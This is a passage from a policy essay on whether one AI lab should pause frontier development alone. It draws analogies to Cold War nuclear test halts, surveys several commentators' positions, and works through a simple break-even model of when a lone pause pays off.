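OpenAI took a similar position that week, saying that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). Both companies have since slowed some of their own work without waiting for anyone else, but neither has stopped developing new models.

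In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the point about authoritarian states depends on what rivals do. The benefits would count against a full stop even if every lab joined it. His position on stopping altogether therefore looks like Reagan's on testing, and a rival that halted all its work could not expect Anthropic to do the same. He wants everyone to slow down, however, so his position on that is closer to the assurance game.

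A lab that stops may also lose its influence over the others. Amodei thinks a company sets an example most effectively when it is in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place too, and Amodei agrees but thinks the effect is weaker. Researchers who want to work on the newest models can also leave for a competitor. David Manheim, commenting on the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, wrote that a halt by one company or country "differentially advantages the least responsible actors".

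### Saving the lead for later

In his essay "Against SURA", the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the idea that a careful lab must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever its rivals do. By his own account in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, his first choice is a pause that all companies and governments agree on, and his second is a pause among the companies most worried about safety. His fallback is for those companies to build the longest lead they can and spend it on safety work just before AI becomes most dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises his main argument as being that a lone stop may help the campaign for a global pause but ruins this fallback if the campaign fails.

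A good reason to save a slowdown for later is that researchers will then have more capable models to study and to help them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this point but warns that anyone who plans to slow down later may never do it. People may not agree that the time has come until AI has already passed that point.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Alexander's plan is equivalent to an openly aggressive plan to win the race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and should therefore get there first. The security dilemma also applies here, because a competitor cannot see whether a lab is building a lead to make AI safe or to dominate the market.

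### The case for stopping alone

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in August 2026 that no lab should be doing capabilities research. He denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought the situation was dangerous enough that a lab should stop regardless of what the others did, and that its stopping would make it "easier and more peer-compatible" for others to stop too. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and replies that things were not yet that bad, though Mowshowitz was much less sure of this than two weeks earlier.

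The AI Futures Project wants AI research paused as soon as possible, both to buy time and, in Lifland's words, to "signal seriousness to China". Lifland writes that the United States should then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown and, if China seemed determined to race anyway, resume development only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead could cover.

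This proposal resembles Gorbachev's halt, with an added plan for what to do if it fails. But it applies to the whole country, and Chinese leaders would learn much less from a single lab's pause. They would see one American company stop while its competitors continued with the US government's encouragement, and they could reasonably conclude that the government's intentions had not changed.

Other critics think Anthropic's present steps are too small to matter. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first took Amodei's call for pacing as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the figure to 85 after Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. He calculated that if humanity were six generations of models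 away from losing control, six 14-day waits would add 84 days.

Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally delay or avoid doing so, so a lab doesn't need to ask whether rivals will follow. His argument is most convincing if the lab is far ahead of everyone else. If a competitor would build the same system a few weeks later, the lab avoids the guilt by stopping but delays the danger by only those few weeks.

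Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views here, takes a position between these two sides. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he says that companies and governments should at least build the ability to stop if evidence of danger grows. He also worries that badly designed restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

### More rivals and a shorter lead

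The nuclear record applies to an AI lab only to the extent that the lab resembles a nuclear power. One difference is that a lab has more competitors. The main test halts involved two rivals, while thousands of startups, academic laboratories and open-source groups work on AI, according to Fudan University. Most of them cannot train a frontier model, so far fewer could undermine a pause among the leaders. But there are still more than two that could, which weakens the case for one lab stopping alone.

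The superpowers could also ignore smaller rivals. After 1963 they tolerated French and Chinese atmospheric tests because neither country was close to catching up. A leading AI lab, by contrast, may be only a few months ahead of its rivals.

A larger group makes it more likely that somebody will respond. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's first essay in September. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than adopting one, and most of the four have not announced a delay since.

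The most serious reason to doubt that the nuclear cases apply to a lab is that the longer it pauses, the less it has to protect it. Osgood could tell governments to take small risks because their nuclear deterrent would survive a halt. A lab can go on selling its existing models, but they lose much of their value once a competitor releases something better.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Catching up would take longer because Chinese developers make much of their progress by using American discoveries and by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, and a halt would leave them less to copy. A single lab would not get this extra time by stopping, because Chinese developers could still copy its American competitors.

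Falling behind is less dangerous for a company than for a state. Gorbachev's critics feared for their country's survival, but a lab that misjudges its rivals loses customers and staff. It can probably also restart faster than the United States resumed atmospheric tests in 1962, if its researchers have stayed.

The nuclear cases suggest another difficulty, because rivals followed most readily when both sides had finished a round of testing or weapons building. The leading AI labs are all in the middle of a build-up, as the United States was in 1985, so pausing would mean interrupting work they want to do.

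### Training that outsiders cannot see

Training a model produces no signal as detectable as the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test. Fudan University contrasts missile silos, which inspectors can find, with private data centres, where a company could train a model in secret. Anthropic has acknowledged that a pause in AI would be harder to verify than nuclear arms control.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about monitoring computing power, because the chips for frontier AI come through a very specific supply chain. Research into better algorithms is much harder to monitor, and it also lets a lab get more capability out of any computing power it has hidden. A lab could keep its promise not to start a large training run and still spend the pause improving the next one.

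All this counts against a lone pause, because suspicious competitors will assume that the work continues. But the lab can reduce their suspicion. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access could check how an American company uses its computing power, and that whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh. Secrets are also harder to keep at a company whose employees can join competitors than they were at a Soviet test site.

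As with Reagan, better inspection would not persuade a rival that wants to keep going, only one that is afraid of being cheated.

### Companies instead of states

Investors can punish a company for stopping, although Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay. A company that wants to sell shares also gives outsiders a reason to distrust its motives that doesn't apply to a government halting nuclear tests, though the government may be seeking an advantage too. Anthropic filed confidential papers for a stock market listing on 1 June, called for the option of a global pause on 4 June, and released two new models on 9 June. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition or slow it down, according to Fudan University.

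Competition law is an obstacle to labs pausing together, but usually not to one lab pausing alone. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has therefore proposed an industry group with narrow exemptions from antitrust law, modelled on voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act. Its members could share safety practices, pay for independent checks and enforce coordinated delays. Until such a group exists, a lab may find it easier to pause first than to negotiate a joint pause, which was not true of the superpowers when they halted nuclear tests.

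Unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, AI companies are also subject to governments that can order them to stop. Congress could require every American lab to match one lab's pause, much as it imposed a nuclear test halt on President Bush in 1992. A lab's pause could therefore succeed without persuading any competitor, if it convinced lawmakers that a slowdown was bearable. An American law would not cover Chinese developers, and only their own government could require them to pause.

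### Danger from one's own product

The main danger in the Cold War came from the rival's weapons. A government that halted tests gave up improvements to its own arsenal and got no extra protection unless its rival also held back. Fallout was an exception, because a state that stopped testing in the atmosphere spared its own citizens some radiation whether or not anyone followed.

A careless AI lab endangers itself as well as everyone else. OpenAI's pauses gave it time to repair its defences after the July attack, and that benefit did not depend on what Anthropic or Google did. Of the differences from the nuclear case, this one most favours stopping alone, and it makes the nuclear record too pessimistic a guide to short pauses for specific repairs. It is a weaker argument for a long pause, because a competitor with the same problems could still cause the same disaster.

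### A break-even example

Suppose a lab that pauses gains B if its rivals match the pause and loses L if they don't, both compared with everybody carrying on. If p is the chance of a match, the pause is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. It pays when

p > L/(L + B)

With B at 4 and L at 1, the chance of a match must be above 20 percent.

If three rivals all have to pause and each has an independent 60 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all three pause is 0.6³, or about 22 percent, which is just enough. With a fourth rival, it drops to 13 percent. Labs watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent. If Irving is right, each lab that stops makes the next more likely to stop, and the chance that they all pause would be higher than these figures.

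Much of the argument about lone pauses is about the size of L. Somebody who fears that an authoritarian state would take the lead might put L at 16 instead of 1, and a pause would then be worthwhile only if the chance of rivals matching it were above 80 percent. Somebody who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it would put L near zero, since being overtaken would make little difference. People also disagree about B. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software would become an all-powerful system, and anyone who agrees will expect less benefit even from a joint pause.

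The calculation so far assumes that rivals slow down only if the lab pauses. Suppose instead there is a 20 percent chance they would slow down anyway, and the lab assigns a value of 3 to carrying on while they slow down. Not pausing is then worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If pausing raises the chance to 30 percent, its value is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so the lab does slightly better by carrying on. Pausing now breaks even at a 32 percent chance, up from 20 percent. This matters in 2026 because the summer's incidents gave every lab its own reasons to slow down.

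The answer changes again if the pause makes the lab's models safer. If the repairs are worth 0.5 whether or not anyone follows, the same pause is worth 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the break-even chance falls to 22 percent. Once the repairs are worth more than 0.6, the lab should pause even if pausing leaves the chance that its rivals slow down at 20 percent.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a real lab, but the example can still help find where two people disagree, because someone can consistently support a pause for repairs while expecting no rival to follow, or oppose it while expecting many to.

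### What Osgood's rules would ask of a lab

Suppose a lab announces on 1 March that it will postpone a large training run, due to start on 1 April, for at least three months. It describes this as the first step in a policy of slowing the race and invites competitors to take a step of their own choosing. Outside evaluators confirm that the run was scheduled and report each month that it has not begun. The lab keeps selling its existing models and moves researchers from the postponed run to safety work.

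By the end of June, one competitor has delayed a run of its own. The lab extends its pause and widens it to include small experiments aimed at improving capabilities. If nobody had responded, Osgood would have advised another step of about the same size in a different field, such as waiting longer before using new models in the lab's research.

Anthropic's November delay also has a minimum length, but it came with no direct invitation to competitors and no promise of a larger step if they responded.

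In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposed something closer to Osgood's strategy. A lab would stop work on capabilities, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others did not follow. It would define the pause to suit its own teams and tighten the definition later with other companies and countries. Using its own definition would let the lab start quickly, but it would also make it easier for an insincere lab to leave out whatever it most wanted to continue, so outsiders would need to see the lab's schedule from before the pause.

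Osgood wanted the initiator to keep taking steps even if rivals didn't respond, whereas Irving's lab would give up. Irving's version is more realistic for a company with a short lead. A three-month pause could use up a three-month lead, leaving none for the larger steps that are supposed to follow. Without a deterrent to protect it, a lab can probably take only one or two steps.

A fixed end date limits the loss, but it also lets competitors know how long they have to wait. If halving the pause cut L from 1 to 0.5, the break-even chance in the simplest example would fall from 20 to 11 percent. But competitors would have half as long to respond, so they would be less likely to match the pause.

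In a footnote, the AI Futures Project suggests that outside checks might eventually let labs de-escalate a little at a time, because once every lab trusts the same risk assessments, their rivalry becomes a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It adds that this arrangement would be very fragile, because one company could break away and set everyone racing again.

### A promise to pause if others do

The lab could instead promise to pause as soon as certain competitors agree to. It would lose nothing if they ignored the offer. In the simplest example, a real pause with a 30 percent chance of a match is worth 0.5. A conditional promise is worth as much if it has a 12.5 percent chance of producing a joint pause, since 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. If the real pause also brought repairs worth 0.5, the promise would need a 25 percent chance to match it.

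A promise of this kind is weak evidence of good intentions, because a lab that expects its rivals to refuse can make it without expecting to have to act on it. Competitors may also argue about the terms for years, as the negotiators in Geneva did. If they do agree, one of them could keep training in secret, and the lab that kept its promise would suffer the loss it had tried to avoid. Antitrust law is another obstacle.

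Irving doubts the common assumption that companies would find a conditional promise easier to make. To keep one, a company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors have stopped, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

Earlier promises support his doubt. In an August letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that each had promised to stop development under certain conditions. Those conditions concerned danger and safeguards, not competitors, but the companies had to judge for themselves whether they had been met. Sanders thought they had, but Anthropic saw no need to pause.

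A lab could combine the two approaches by pausing for three months whatever happens and promising to extend the pause if competitors join. This would show good faith at the start and limit the lab's loss if none joined. But the lab would then have to restart on the date it had given. If it kept extending the pause, competitors would learn that they could benefit from its restraint without pausing themselves.
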